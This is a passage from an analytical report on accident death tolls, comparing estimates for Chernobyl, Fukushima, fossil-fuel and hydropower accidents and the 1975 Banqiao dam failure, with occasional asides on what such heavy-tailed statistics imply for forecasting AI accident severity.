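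Thyroid cancer is the one disease that researchers can clearly link to the fallout in the general population. Radioactive iodine settled on pasture, and children drank the contaminated milk. Between 1991 and 2015, doctors in Ukraine, Belarus and the affected parts of Russia found 19,233 thyroid cancers in people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) linked about a quarter of them, some 4,800 cases, to radiation. Mass screening probably accounts for many of the others, because it finds tumours that would never have caused harm. Thyroid cancer is rarely fatal in the young. Using survival rates of 92 to 98 percent, Our World in Data expects between 96 and 385 deaths from the cases linked to radiation. Its best approximation for the whole accident is 300 to 500 deaths, which assumes that the fallout caused almost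 no other fatal cancers among the public.

### How the linear no-threshold model works

The larger estimates use the linear no-threshold model. It assumes that the risk of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, and that no dose is too small to carry some risk. The unit of dose is the sievert (Sv), which adjusts for the biological damage that different kinds of radiation do. An average European receives about 1 millisievert (mSv), a thousandth of a sievert, from natural sources each year. The calculation has two steps:

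collective dose = number of people × average dose

predicted deaths = collective dose × risk coefficient

The risk coefficient is the number of fatal cancers per sievert. At 5 percent per sievert, there would be five extra deaths among 100 people who each receive 1 Sv, and also among 100,000 people who each receive 1 mSv, because only the number of people multiplied by the dose each receives matters.

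*The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2006) applies the method to the whole northern hemisphere. It uses a collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts, estimated by Burton Bennett, a former scientific secretary of UNSCEAR. Bennett estimated how much radioactive caesium fell at each distance from the plant, converted the deposits into doses and multiplied by the population of each region. By his estimate, people in the former Soviet Union received about 36 percent of the total dose, people in the rest of Europe 53 percent and people elsewhere 11 percent.

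The coefficient comes mainly from studies of people who survived the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They received their dose all at once, whereas people who live with fallout receive it slowly. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, halves the risk to allow for this, on the evidence of animal and cell studies. BEIR VII, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, divides it by 1.5, and some researchers make no reduction. Fairlie and Sumner start from 10 percent per sievert and work out all three cases:

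- Divided by 2, the coefficient is 5 percent, and 600,000 × 0.05 = 30,000 deaths.
- Divided by 1.5, it is about 6.7 percent, which gives 40,000 deaths.
- With no reduction, it stays at 10 percent, which gives 60,000 deaths.

### From 4,000 deaths to almost a million

In September 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of eight UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, announced that up to 4,000 people could eventually die from the accident. The joint press release, WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), credited the figure to an international team of more than 100 scientists. Scientific American traced it to a 1996 paper by seven scientists, led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis. The figure covers about 600,000 people: the emergency workers of 1986 and 1987, the evacuees and the residents of the most contaminated areas.

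The Forum's full health report also covers 6.8 million people in less contaminated parts of the three countries. Their average dose was only 7 mSv, but the model predicts another 4,970 deaths among them, for a total of 8,930. Fairlie and Sumner call the omission of these deaths from the headline figure manipulative. The press release does name the groups included, but its opening sentence gives 4,000 as the total, and many readers will have taken it that way. Dividing the predicted deaths by the collective dose gives about 11 percent per sievert, more than twice the value that the International Commission recommends, so the risk coefficient was not the reason for the low number.

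Cardis and a larger team later extended the projection to 40 European countries with 570 million people. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2018), a briefing on their 2006 study, uses the BEIR VII risk models to predict about 16,000 deaths by 2065, roughly the end of an average lifespan for Europeans born in the year of the accident. The 95 percent interval is 6,700 to 38,000, but it doesn't fully account for the possibility that risk may not rise linearly with dose at very low doses.

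The highest well-known estimate, 985,000 deaths worldwide by 2004, comes from a book by the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues, which the New York Academy of Sciences published in English in 2009. They reached it mainly by comparing death rates in more and less contaminated regions and attributing the difference to fallout. The Academy did not have the book peer reviewed, and most radiation scientists reject the estimate. Death rates in the former Soviet Union changed for many reasons in those years, including poverty, alcohol and smoking. Cardis and colleagues found that cancer deaths among adults in Belarus and Ukraine rose alongside deaths from other causes, which makes radiation an unlikely explanation. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the doses. Dividing it by Bennett's 600,000 person-sieverts gives 1.6 deaths per sievert, which is 16 times the highest coefficient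 in the TORCH calculation, even without counting cancers after 2004.

| Deaths | Population covered | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Plant and emergency workers | First weeks | Individual cases |
| 300–500 | The same workers, and people exposed as children | Lifetime | Individual cases and thyroid cancer survival rates |
| 4,000 | 600,000 most exposed people | Lifetime | Linear model, about 11% per Sv |
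| 9,000 | 7.4 million people in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine | Lifetime | Linear model, about 11% per Sv |
| 16,000 | 570 million people in Europe | To 2065 | BEIR VII models |
| 30,000–60,000 | Northern hemisphere | No end date | Linear model, 5–10% per Sv |
| 985,000 | World | To 2004 | Differences in regional death rates |

Most of the increase from 4,000 to 60,000 comes from counting people who received smaller and smaller doses. WISE's *The Chernobyl death toll*, a survey by an anti-nuclear group, lists similar studies with estimates as high as 93,000. Gronlund (2011), in *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?*, suggests the uncertainties are so large that it may be best to cite only orders of magnitude.

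### Can tiny doses be multiplied by millions of people?

According to World Nuclear News' *UN approves radiation advice*, UNSCEAR does not recommend multiplying low doses by large populations to estimate cases of disease when the added dose is no greater than natural background radiation. Most of the people covered by the larger estimates of Chernobyl deaths received added doses far below that background level.

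The problem is clearest in the populations furthest from the plant. Fairlie and Sumner calculate that 4 billion people in the northern hemisphere outside Europe will receive an average of 0.025 mSv from Chernobyl over 70 years. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) gives a higher dose, about 0.035 mSv, for one flight across the United States. The Chernobyl doses to these 4 billion people add up to 100,000 person-sieverts, or 5,000 deaths at a 5 percent risk of death per sievert. Each person's added risk is about 1 in 800,000. Nobody has measured the effect of a dose that small, and if it has no effect, none of these deaths will occur.

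Larger studies will not easily settle the death toll. The 16,000 deaths that Cardis and colleagues predict would be about 0.01 percent of all cancer deaths in the population, which implies some 160 million cancer deaths from other causes. Chance alone would make that total vary by about 13,000, and changes in smoking, diagnosis and record-keeping matter much more. For the 600,000 most exposed people, chance variation is small compared with the 4,000 predicted deaths, but it is hard to find a comparison group that received no fallout and smoked, drank and saw doctors at the same rate.

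A study that found no higher cancer rates closer to the plant in Ukraine is weak evidence for a safe dose, though Our World in Data takes it as a sign that there is one. The average dose in the most contaminated regions of Belarus and Russia over 20 years was about 10 mSv. Even at a risk of 10 percent per sievert, this adds 0.1 percentage points to a lifetime risk of fatal cancer of about 25 percent. A study of regional cancer rates would probably find no increase whether or not the linear model is right.

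Defenders of the model reply that an uncertain risk is not the same as no risk. The Ecologist's *Chernobyl*, an opinion piece, accuses nuclear advocates of confusing the two and argues that the model is the only way to estimate the total. Fairlie and Sumner argue that a single track of radiation through one cell nucleus can start the change that leads to cancer, so there is no obvious dose at which the risk should disappear. They cite evidence of excess cancers at doses of 10 to 50 mSv, and point out that the risk at lower doses could be higher or lower than a straight line predicts. An argument against the model is that cells repair damage to their DNA, and may do so more successfully when the damage is slight.

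The Forum's prediction of 4,000 deaths depends much less than the other estimates on the model's most disputed assumption, that there is no threshold dose below which radiation doesn't cause cancer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cites a 2020 review which concluded that any threshold would not be above 10 mSv. If the threshold were exactly 10 mSv, most of the 3,800 deaths predicted among emergency workers and residents of the strictly controlled zones would remain, because these groups received averages of 100 mSv and 50 mSv. The next 6.8 million people averaged 7 mSv and Europeans as a whole 0.5 mSv, so nearly all the deaths predicted for them would disappear, except among people whose doses were well above average. If there is no threshold, however, the 4,000 figure is incomplete.

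In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the linear model and the rule that plants must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026 the commission proposed keeping the linear model, because it found no alternative that was ready to use and had scientific consensus behind it. It proposed dropping ALARA, which it says has led operators to spend heavily on removing trivial doses. Pappas explains that the legal limit for the public would stay at 1 mSv a year above background, but operators would no longer have to try to lower a dose already below 0.25 mSv. The Department of Energy had already abandoned ALARA in January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

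In a survey of radiation protection experts described in E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026), only 3 percent thought the model was accurate, while 73 percent thought the evidence at low doses was inconclusive. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, which strongly opposes dropping ALARA, agrees with the commission that cancer risk is proportional to dose. They disagree about how much effort small risks justify, and the proposed rule gives no reason to revise the Chernobyl projections.

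### Fukushima: radiation and evacuation

At Fukushima the response to the accident killed far more people than radiation is known to have. Explosions and burns injured 40 to 50 people, but none of them died. In 2018 the Japanese government attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation. UNSCEAR described the public's doses as generally low or very low and expected no discernible rise in disease, though radiation could still cause some cancers, too few to detect.

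More than 160,000 people left the Fukushima area, some under orders and others because they feared further radioactive releases. Many spent months in crowded gyms and schools, and some patients lost their places in care homes. Our World in Data reports that, one year after the accident, the government attributed 573 deaths to the physical and mental stress of evacuation, and that the count had reached 2,313 by September 2020. These deaths are hard to separate from the effects of the earthquake and tsunami, which damaged hospitals and homes across the region.

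The Fukushima evacuation is very unlikely to have saved as many lives as the 2,313 deaths attributed to it, even if every small dose of radiation is harmful. By a rough calculation using the linear model, with a risk of 5 percent per sievert, preventing 2,313 deaths would mean avoiding about 46,000 person-sieverts. Shared among 160,000 people, that is about 290 mSv each, or 145 mSv if the risk is 10 percent per sievert. The 600,000 people in the Chernobyl Forum's estimate, including the emergency workers, received an average of only 66 mSv. Masaharu Tsubokura, a doctor who advised survivors for ten years, also thinks the evacuations were a much greater danger to health than the radiation.

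Officials at Fukushima ordered people to leave without knowing how large the release would be. They widened the evacuation zone from 3 to 10 and then 20 kilometres while the accident was still getting worse, and a larger release could have justified the same decision. A slower evacuation of hospitals and care homes, with somewhere suitable for patients to go, might have prevented many of the evacuation deaths, while people nearest the plant could still have left quickly. At Chernobyl, the Soviet authorities acted too slowly, and an early warning about contaminated milk could have prevented many of the thyroid cancers.

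The Chernobyl projections leave out deaths from relocation. About 350,000 people had to move, and WHO reports that the later moves did little to reduce their exposure to radiation. If relocation there had been as deadly as at Fukushima, where deaths equalled about 1.4 percent of those who left, it would have killed about 5,000 people, more than the Forum's headline estimate of 4,000 deaths from radiation. The true number is probably lower, because many of Fukushima's victims were already frail, but it is probably not zero. Comparing the 4,000 deaths at Chernobyl with the 2,313 at Fukushima therefore means comparing projected deaths from radiation with deaths from relocation.

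### What delayed deaths do to the accident record

The choice of what to count can reverse the ranking of accidents. The table below compares the two nuclear accidents with two dam disasters from Hirschberg's data, using 4,000 to 60,000 deaths for Chernobyl.

| Accident | Immediate deaths | Rank | With delayed and evacuation deaths | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banqiao and Shimantan dams, China, 1975 | 26,000 | 1 | 26,000 | 1 or 2 |
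| Belci dam, Romania, 1991 | 116 | 2 | 116 | 4 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 30 | 3 | 4,000–60,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 0 | 4 | 2,314 | 3 |

The second ranking is unfair to nuclear power because it adds delayed deaths only for the nuclear accidents. Survivors of a flood can also die later from disease, hunger or the stress of losing their homes, but few researchers have modelled those deaths as carefully as cancers from radiation. If a list includes delayed deaths only where someone has estimated them, it partly measures how much attention each hazard has received. The same bias could affect records of AI harm, where a small injury to each of millions of users is easier to miss than one death.

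The choice of death toll for Chernobyl affects a fitted severity distribution less than it affects the ranking, but it still matters. Suppose a catalogue has 25 accidents with at least 30 deaths each, and their tail exponent is 1 when Chernobyl is counted as 30 deaths. Counting it as 4,000 lowers the exponent to 0.84, and counting it as 60,000 lowers it to 0.77. Both changes are close to the exponent's standard error, which is 0.2 for a catalogue this small. However, an accident with at least 30,000 deaths, 1,000 times the threshold, is about five times as likely with an exponent of 0.77 as with an exponent of 1.

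The problem remains if we convert deaths into money. Wheatley and colleagues valued each death at $6 million in their 2015 preprint. At that rate, 30 deaths add $180 million to the cost of Chernobyl and 60,000 add $360 billion. The $360 billion is about as much as the highest estimate of the accident's entire cost in their later database.

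## How do coal, oil, gas, hydropower and nuclear power compare?

Between 1969 and 2000 there were 1,870 energy accidents that killed at least five people each, and together they killed 81,258. These totals come from the Energy-related Severe Accident Database (ENSAD), which the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), a Swiss research centre, set up in the 1990s. About 79 percent of the accidents and 89 percent of the deaths happened outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But OECD countries had 78 percent of the insured losses, so a ranking by those losses would look very different from a ranking by deaths.

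ENSAD applies the same definitions to several industries, so researchers can compare their severity distributions directly. The exception is nuclear power, whose figures come mostly from probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) because Chernobyl is the only nuclear accident that has killed five or more people immediately.

### What ENSAD counts

The database has about 23,500 records for 1970 to 2016, including 4,067 accidents with five or more deaths, according to *Dynamics of severe accidents in the oil & gas energy sector* (Mignan, Spada and colleagues, 2022). An accident also counts as severe if it causes 10 injuries, 200 evacuees, $5 million of damage, a very large oil spill or clean-up, or an extensive ban on eating local food. Most comparisons use only deaths, because sources report them more reliably than injuries or costs. That criterion excludes Fukushima, despite its mass evacuation.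 Deliberate attacks go into a separate database, according to PSI's *Risk Assessment*.

The threshold of five deaths keeps the records fairly complete, even in countries with weak reporting, but it excludes a lot of harm. In Chinese coal mining, severe accidents cause only about 30 percent of accidental deaths.

ENSAD covers whole energy chains, from exploration and mining through transport and storage to generation and waste. This is essential for fossil fuels because few of the deaths happen at power stations. Coal accidents kill mainly miners, while oil and gas accidents also kill people near pipelines, depots and tankers.

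To compare energy chains of different sizes, analysts divide deaths by the electricity produced, usually measured in gigawatt-years. One gigawatt-year is roughly what a large power station generates in a year at full power. For fossil fuels, they estimate the electricity by multiplying the fuel's heat content by 0.35, the efficiency of a typical power station. This treats all oil as if power stations burned it, although much of it goes into vehicles.

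### From accident records to an F-N curve

Burgherr, Eckle and Hirschberg (2011) give the fullest account of the method in *Final report on Severe Accident Risks including Key Indicators*, written for SECURE, an EU energy security project. They estimated frequency and severity separately, then combined them.

The frequency, n, is the number of severe accidents per gigawatt-year. Burgherr and his co-authors estimated it using only the years 2000 to 2008, because the frequency had been falling in OECD countries since 1970 and rising elsewhere. They pooled all the accidents from 1970 to 2008 to estimate severity, p(N), which is the probability that a severe accident kills N people. They took the probabilities for smaller accidents, which are plentiful, directly from the data. For the largest accidents they fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, raising the threshold until the fitted tail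 stopped changing.

The F-N curve then follows from one formula:

F(N) = n × ∫ p(N′) dN′, integrated from N to infinity

The integral is the share of severe accidents that kill N people or more. Multiplying it by n turns the share into a frequency.

Severe coal accidents in OECD countries killed 2,239 people in 86 accidents, an average of 26 each. Dividing the published rate of 0.072 deaths per gigawatt-year by 26 gives about 0.0028 severe accidents per gigawatt-year, or one every 360 gigawatt-years. If 1.8 percent of them kill more than 120 people, accidents of that size happen 0.0028 × 0.018 = 0.00005 times per gigawatt-year, or once every 20,000 gigawatt-years.

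### Three numbers from one curve

The SECURE report reduces each curve to three indicators:

- R1 is the expected number of deaths per gigawatt-year from severe accidents.
- R2 is the number of deaths that accidents exceed with a frequency of 0.00005 per gigawatt-year. For OECD coal it is the 120 deaths in the example above.
- R3 is the average number of deaths in accidents that exceed R2.

| Energy chain | R1 | R2 | R3 |
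|---|---|---|---|
| **OECD countries** | | | |
| Coal | 0.072 | 120 | 198 |
| Oil | 0.041 | 97 | 334 |
| Natural gas | 0.050 | 77 | 274 |
| Hydropower | 0.0027 | 14* | – |
| Nuclear, existing Swiss reactor type | 0.0073 | 10,240† | – |
| Nuclear, newer design (EPR) in Switzerland | 0.00001 | 48,800† | – |
| **Other countries** | | | |
| Coal, without China | 1.08 | 990 | 2,554 |
| Coal, China, 2000–2009 | 3.14 | 215* | – |
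| Oil | 1.69 | 3,834 | 15,365 |
| Natural gas | 0.20 | 287 | 821 |
| Hydropower | 2.13 | 22,982 | 48,476 |
| Nuclear (Chernobyl) | 0.030 | 33,000† | – |

\* Largest recorded accident. † Modelled maximum, or for Chernobyl an estimate that includes latent deaths.

For the same amount of energy, coal accidents kill 15 times as many people outside the OECD and China as in the OECD, oil accidents 41 times as many and gas accidents 4 times as many. China recorded 11,302 deaths in severe coal accidents between 1994 and 1999, more than all energy chains in the OECD caused in 39 years. Earlier Chinese records are too incomplete to use. The hydropower figures outside the OECD depend heavily on one event, the Banqiao and Shimantan dam failures, without which R1 falls from 2.13 to 0.95.

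R2 and R3 can also be used to estimate the tail exponent α, because R3 divided by R2 equals α/(α − 1) in a simple Pareto tail. This gives an α of about 2.5 for OECD coal, 1.4 for OECD oil and gas, and 1.3 for oil elsewhere. These tails are heavy, but their means are finite. R3 would be infinite with the exponent of 0.55 that Wheatley and colleagues fitted to nuclear costs. An accident 100 times larger is about 13 times rarer with an exponent of 0.55 and about 630 times rarer with 1.4, so a forecast of AI accidents based on one of these tails will depend heavily on the industry and measure of harm chosen.

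### Oil or coal, and by how much?

Spada and Burgherr (2023), in *Comparative Accident Risk Assessment of Energy System Technologies for the Energy Transition*, extended the OECD record to 2020. They count 113 severe coal accidents with 2,691 deaths, 214 oil accidents with 3,977 deaths, and 127 gas accidents with 1,537 deaths. Dividing the deaths by their figures for energy output gives 0.060 deaths per gigawatt-year for oil, 0.041 for coal and 0.027 for gas. All three fossil fuels still have higher death rates than nuclear power or hydropower, but oil has moved from the lowest rate of the three to the highest.

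Some of the change comes from method, because the SECURE report uses recent accident frequencies while the update averages over half a century. The update's output figures also look odd. An earlier paper, Spada, Burgherr and Hirschberg's *Comparative Assessment of Severe Accidents Risk in the Energy Sector*, puts OECD coal at 18,792 gigawatt-years for 1970 to 2008, or about 480 a year. The update's total of 65,621 for 1970 to 2020 works out at nearly 1,300 a year. That is 2.7 times as much, close to the factor of 2.9 that would result from leaving out the conversion from heat to electricity. If the update did leave it out, its death rates for fossil fuels are almost three times too low, and the gap between fossil fuels and nuclear power is wider than it appears. The ranking of the fossil fuels against one another is tentative.

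### Ranking by average and by worst case

Nuclear power and hydropower in OECD countries are near the safe end of a ranking by R1, and fossil fuels are at the dangerous end. Nuclear power and large dams are the most dangerous when ranked by worst case. Burgherr and Hirschberg (2014) conclude in *Comparative risk assessment of severe accidents in the energy sector* that no technology is best or worst in every respect.

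The two nuclear designs in the table show the conflict most clearly. The EPR, a newer and more powerful reactor, has an expected death rate almost 700 times lower than the existing type, but its modelled worst accident would kill nearly five times as many people.

Both rankings have played a part in European policy. In 2021 the EU's Joint Research Centre assessed whether nuclear power should count as a sustainable investment. It concluded that modern nuclear plants have the lowest death rates of any way of generating electricity, according to Foro Nuclear's *Expert report suggests nuclear qualifies as green taxonomy investment*, an article from an industry body. The assessment also gave maximum deaths, but the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Sustainability at risk* (2021) objected that the two indicators together are too narrow and that the theoretical analyses behind them carry uncertainties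 the assessment does not discuss. According to Oeko-Institut's *Nuclear energy*, the indicators leave out the number of people evacuated or relocated, the land contaminated and the economic damage. Fukushima supports that objection, since its main harms hardly appear in a count of immediate deaths.

Expected deaths already include the worst case, weighted by its probability. The maximum is worth considering separately if one accident with 10,000 deaths is worse than 1,000 accidents with 10 deaths each. It may well be, because a single large accident could overwhelm hospitals or leave a region uninhabitable. The maximum is also useful to anyone who doubts the probabilities, because it depends less on them.

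### The nuclear maximum is not on the same scale

The R2 figures of 120 deaths for coal and 10,240 for nuclear power aren't directly comparable because they refer to different frequencies. Coal accidents exceed 120 deaths once in 20,000 gigawatt-years, while 10,240 is the number of deaths that would result from the largest release of radioactivity the analysts considered credible, however rare.

We can calculate from the table how much this matters. An accident that killed 10,240 people once in 20,000 gigawatt-years would alone cause 0.51 deaths per gigawatt-year, about 70 times the 0.0073 that the model gives for all nuclear accidents together. In the model, such an accident must therefore be at least 70 times rarer. At coal's frequency of once in 20,000 gigawatt-years, a nuclear accident in the model could kill at most 145 people, since 145 × 0.00005 is 0.0073. This is about the same as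 coal's 120. For the EPR, the same calculation gives less than one death.

Nuclear power still looks worse for the rarest accidents. Extending the tail for OECD oil to accidents 70 times rarer than its R2 gives roughly 2,000 deaths, well below the 10,240 for nuclear power, though this extrapolates far beyond the recorded accidents.

Hydropower has the opposite problem. Its R2 of 14 deaths in OECD countries is the toll of the only severe accident there, the failure of the Teton dam in the United States in 1976. Analysts who modelled the total failure of a large Swiss dam estimated between 7,125 and 11,050 deaths if nobody received a warning. They put the chance of a Swiss dam failing at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. A large dam and an existing reactor have similar worst cases when modelled in the same way.

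For the F-N curve of OECD hydropower, Burgherr and colleagues took the frequency from the Teton dam failure and the severity distribution from eleven accidents in other countries, excluding Banqiao. They warn that the result is very uncertain, even though all the accidents involved dams. Applying an industrial severity distribution to AI would involve the same kind of borrowing.

### Latent deaths and modelled frequencies

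The nuclear models include latent deaths, but the fossil and hydropower figures cover only deaths recorded at the time. Nuclear power's death rate in OECD countries is therefore low even with latent deaths included, and its high maximum is partly due to counting them.

The Chernobyl row mixes the two kinds of count. Its R2 of 33,000 includes latent deaths across the northern hemisphere, but its R1 of 0.030 can only refer to the 31 immediate deaths. For 33,000 deaths to give a rate of 0.030, output would have to be over a million gigawatt-years, far more than all the world's reactors have ever produced. For 31 deaths, it would be about 1,030 gigawatt-years. At that output, 4,000 deaths would give a rate of 3.9 per gigawatt-year, and 33,000 would give 32, by far the highest in the table. Nuclear power outside the OECD therefore has the lowest rate if only immediate deaths are counted and the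 highest if all 33,000 are. Both rates rest on one accident, and neither is a good guide to reactors of other designs.

The nuclear death rates for OECD countries also depend on modelled accident frequencies, and core damage has been more frequent than most probabilistic safety assessments predict. If the modelled frequencies for the existing Swiss reactor type were ten times too low, its death rate would rise to 0.073, level with OECD coal. The EPR's frequencies would have to be several thousand times too low before its death rate reached that of any fossil fuel.

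### Old accidents and present risks

Updating the frequency of accidents while pooling their severity over four decades assumes that severity has stayed the same even if frequency has changed. Burgherr and colleagues found no significant trend in severity except for coal, but large accidents are so rare that a real change could easily go undetected.

Outside the OECD and China, the fitted tail for coal gives an R2 of 990 deaths, while the deadliest accident in the data, in Zimbabwe in 1972, killed 434 people. Accidents as large as 990 deaths have happened elsewhere. A mine explosion in France killed 1,099 people in 1906, and one in China killed 1,549 in 1942. The SECURE report dismisses both as irrelevant today because machines have replaced many underground workers, and it recommends using the historical maximum of 434 instead of 990. The mechanisation argument is sensible, but accepting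 it means relying on a judgement about mining rather than on the fitted curve.

In 2014, however, six years after the SECURE data end, an accident at the Soma mine in Turkey, an OECD country, killed 301 people. At the average OECD output of about 480 gigawatt-years of coal power a year, R2 implies an accident with more than 120 deaths about every 40 years. Given an R3 of 198, roughly one in ten of those would be as bad as Soma, or about one every 400 years. A single accident does not refute the curve, but it suggests that the curve may underestimate the chance of very deadly coal accidents in the OECD.

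The choice of curve is also open to dispute. Spada and colleagues fitted six distributions to all the severe accidents in each fossil chain and weighted them by how well they matched the data. A lognormal and the similar inverse Gaussian received nearly all the weight, and the generalized Pareto received none. The SECURE report uses the generalized Pareto only for the largest accidents, where theory supports it, so this objection is weaker than it seems. The fits by Spada and colleagues are also questionable, because they give an expected 41 deaths per accident for Chinese coal in the 1990s, while the 11,302 deaths in 818 accidents average only 14.

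A single event can also move the estimates. In 1987 a tanker collided with the ferry Doña Paz in the Philippines, killing 4,386 people, nearly a quarter of all deaths in severe oil accidents outside the OECD since 1970. ENSAD counts the collision as an oil accident because of the tanker's cargo, though most readers would call it a shipping disaster.

### Deaths without an accident

None of these figures include air pollution from plants that are working normally. *Health effects of technologies for power generation* (Hirschberg, Bauer and colleagues, 2016) compares the effects of normal operation with those of accidents and terrorist attacks. It reports that death rates from normal operation are much higher than those from severe accidents, with coal mostly the worst and nuclear power and renewables mostly very good. This probably matters more to a government choosing power stations than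 anything in the table, and it strengthens the case against coal. Leaving pollution out is correct for estimating the size of accidents, because pollution deaths accumulate steadily and have no severity distribution in the sense used here.

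## Why does one dam disaster dominate the record?

On 8 August 1975, the Banqiao dam in China's Henan province collapsed during a typhoon. Sixty-one other dams in the region failed in the same storm. The official death toll is 26,000, which is 87 percent of the deaths recorded in ENSAD for hydropower outside the OECD between 1970 and 2008. The other eleven accidents in that group killed 4,007 people. Some estimates of the Henan toll are many times higher, so almost any statistic about dam accidents depends on how the analyst treats this disaster.

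### The night of the failure

The Chinese government built the Banqiao dam in 1951 and 1952, with advice from Soviet consultants, to control floods, irrigate fields and generate electricity. Cracks soon appeared, and engineers reinforced the earth embankment and raised it by about 3 metres. It became known as the "iron dam". Its design allowed for 530 millimetres of rain in three days, a storm that the planners expected once in 1,000 years.

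Chen Xing, a government hydrologist, had objected that the region was storing too much water and neglecting flood protection. In 1958 an official thought Chen's design for another Henan dam, at Suya Lake, was too cautious and reduced the number of sluice gates from twelve to five. Chen later lost his job. Banqiao also had only five gates, and by 1975 silt was partly blocking them.

Typhoon Nina reached Henan on 5 August and stalled against a cold front. The Banqiao reservoir was nearly full within a day. Floodwater entered the reservoir's management offices and cut the telephone line, so the operators could not receive instructions or report the water level. Officials assessing the danger across the region overlooked Banqiao, partly because they thought the dam could not break. On the night of 7 August water began to run over the top, and workers formed a human chain to repair the embankment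 as it eroded. The dam gave way at about 1 a.m.

The reservoir emptied in six hours. In *The Forgotten and the Dammed*, the engineer Fiona Macleod describes a wave that was 10 kilometres wide and 7 metres high when it reached Suiping, 16 kilometres away. Thirty dams downstream then failed one after another. A common-mode failure is an engineering term for many units failing together because they share a cause. The typhoon caused one at Henan's dams, and it also disabled the communications that could have been used to evacuate people.

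### From 26,000 deaths to 240,000

The government kept the disaster out of the national news and its own reports secret until 2005. The estimates that did emerge differ partly because they count different deaths:

- **26,000** is the current official figure. It covers only people who died in the flood itself.
- **85,000** also covers immediate deaths. It comes from a 1989 study by China's water ministry, which the government later withdrew.
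- **171,000** appears in a list of dam failures in Geotechnical News (2018), among other places. It is usually explained as the official 26,000 plus about 145,000 later deaths from disease and famine.
- **230,000** comes from eight senior members of a government advisory body, several of them leading water engineers. Human Rights Watch publicised it in 1995. Most of these deaths were from hunger, disease, dirty water and untreated wounds.
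- **240,000** is the minimum that Macleod gives. She thinks the true number is probably closer to a million, but cites no evidence for that.

Many people could plausibly have died later, since more than a million were still stranded a week after the flood and over half of the food dropped by aircraft landed in contaminated water. Nobody can now check how many did. The official figure may well be too low even for drownings, because the ministry once published a number three times as high. But most records of other dam failures cover only immediate deaths, so 26,000 or 85,000 is a fairer figure to compare with them than the larger estimates.

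### Hydropower's death rate with and without Banqiao

Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) bases its hydropower rate on a list of accidents since 1965. With 171,000 deaths for Banqiao, the rate is 1.3 deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh), or billion kilowatt-hours. Without Banqiao it is 0.04, about the same as for nuclear, wind and solar power. These rates imply a hydropower output of about 136,000 TWh (171,000 / (1.3 − 0.04)) and about 5,400 deaths in all the other accidents (0.04 × 136,000). We can use these figures to calculate the rate for any other estimate of Banqiao's death toll.

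Evans and Rana's *Historical frequency and impact of dam failures* covers dams of every purpose. It estimates that between 394 and 608 large reservoirs failed worldwide from 1965 to 2020, killing about 40,100 people. If that total includes Banqiao, it must use the official toll, since every other estimate of the deaths at Banqiao is higher than 40,100.

| Toll used for Banqiao | Hydropower deaths per TWh | Share of hydropower deaths | Share of deaths from all large reservoir failures |
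|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 0.04 | – | – |
| 26,000 | 0.23 | 83% | 65% |
| 85,000 | 0.67 | 94% | 86% |
| 171,000 | 1.3 | 97% | 92% |
| 240,000 | 1.8 | 98% | 94% |

The choice of toll changes the death rate eightfold, but Banqiao accounts for most of the deaths whichever toll we use.

The death rate also depends on how much electricity is counted. Business Insider's *California's dam crisis highlights the surprisingly deadly history of hydroelectric power* quotes a rate of 1.0 to 1.6 deaths per 10 TWh, and ScienceAlert raises it to 54.7 by including Banqiao. That is 5.5 deaths per TWh, three times the highest rate in the table. Even with a toll of 230,000, the rate would be 5.5 only if the dams had produced about 42,000 TWh, less than a third of the output behind Our World in Data's rate. When one event causes nearly all the deaths, the rate falls every year as more electricity is generated,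 until the next disaster, whether or not dams are getting safer.

### What happens when analysts leave it out

Leaving Banqiao out removes 87 percent of the deaths recorded for hydropower outside the OECD, but it lowers the death rate that Burgherr and colleagues calculated by only 56 percent, from 2.13 to 0.945 per gigawatt-year. The rate falls less because they fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the remaining accidents. Under that distribution, accidents with more than 3,125 deaths happen 0.00005 times per gigawatt-year and kill 15,231 people on average. That amounts to 0.76 deaths per gigawatt-year, about 80 percent of the total. The deadliest of the eleven remaining accidents, in India in 1979, killed 2,500 people, so most of the estimated risk comes from accidents larger than any of those eleven.

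These fits are unreliable. With Banqiao included, the same multiplication gives 2.42, which is more than the published death rate of 2.13, so the figures cannot all describe one curve. Deriving the tail exponents from the averages, as for coal and oil, gives about 1.9 with Banqiao and 1.3 without it, even though adding an enormous accident should lower the exponent. Twelve accidents are too few to estimate the exponent reliably.

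If we still accept the curve that leaves out Banqiao, an accident with at least 26,000 deaths should happen about once in 290,000 gigawatt-years. The 136,000 TWh generated since 1965 is only about 15,500 gigawatt-years, so the chance of seeing one by now was roughly 1 in 19, or about 1 in 200 for an accident with 171,000 deaths. Banqiao looks like a dragon king only if we count its later deaths but not the later deaths from other floods.

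*Probabilistic Analysis of Dam Accidents Worldwide* (Kalinina, Spada and Burgherr, 2020) covers accidents from 1911 to 2016 but excludes China. It uses a Bayesian hierarchical model, in which the estimate for each group of dams draws partly on the data for all the others, so a group with only one or two accidents gets a moderate estimate instead of an extreme one. Accidents became less frequent for almost every type of dam purpose. They were more frequent outside the OECD, where the worst accidents were also deadlier, and multi-purpose dams did worse than single-purpose dams. Banqiao was a multi-purpose dam outside the OECD, so it belonged to the more dangerous category on both counts, although the analysis excluded it.

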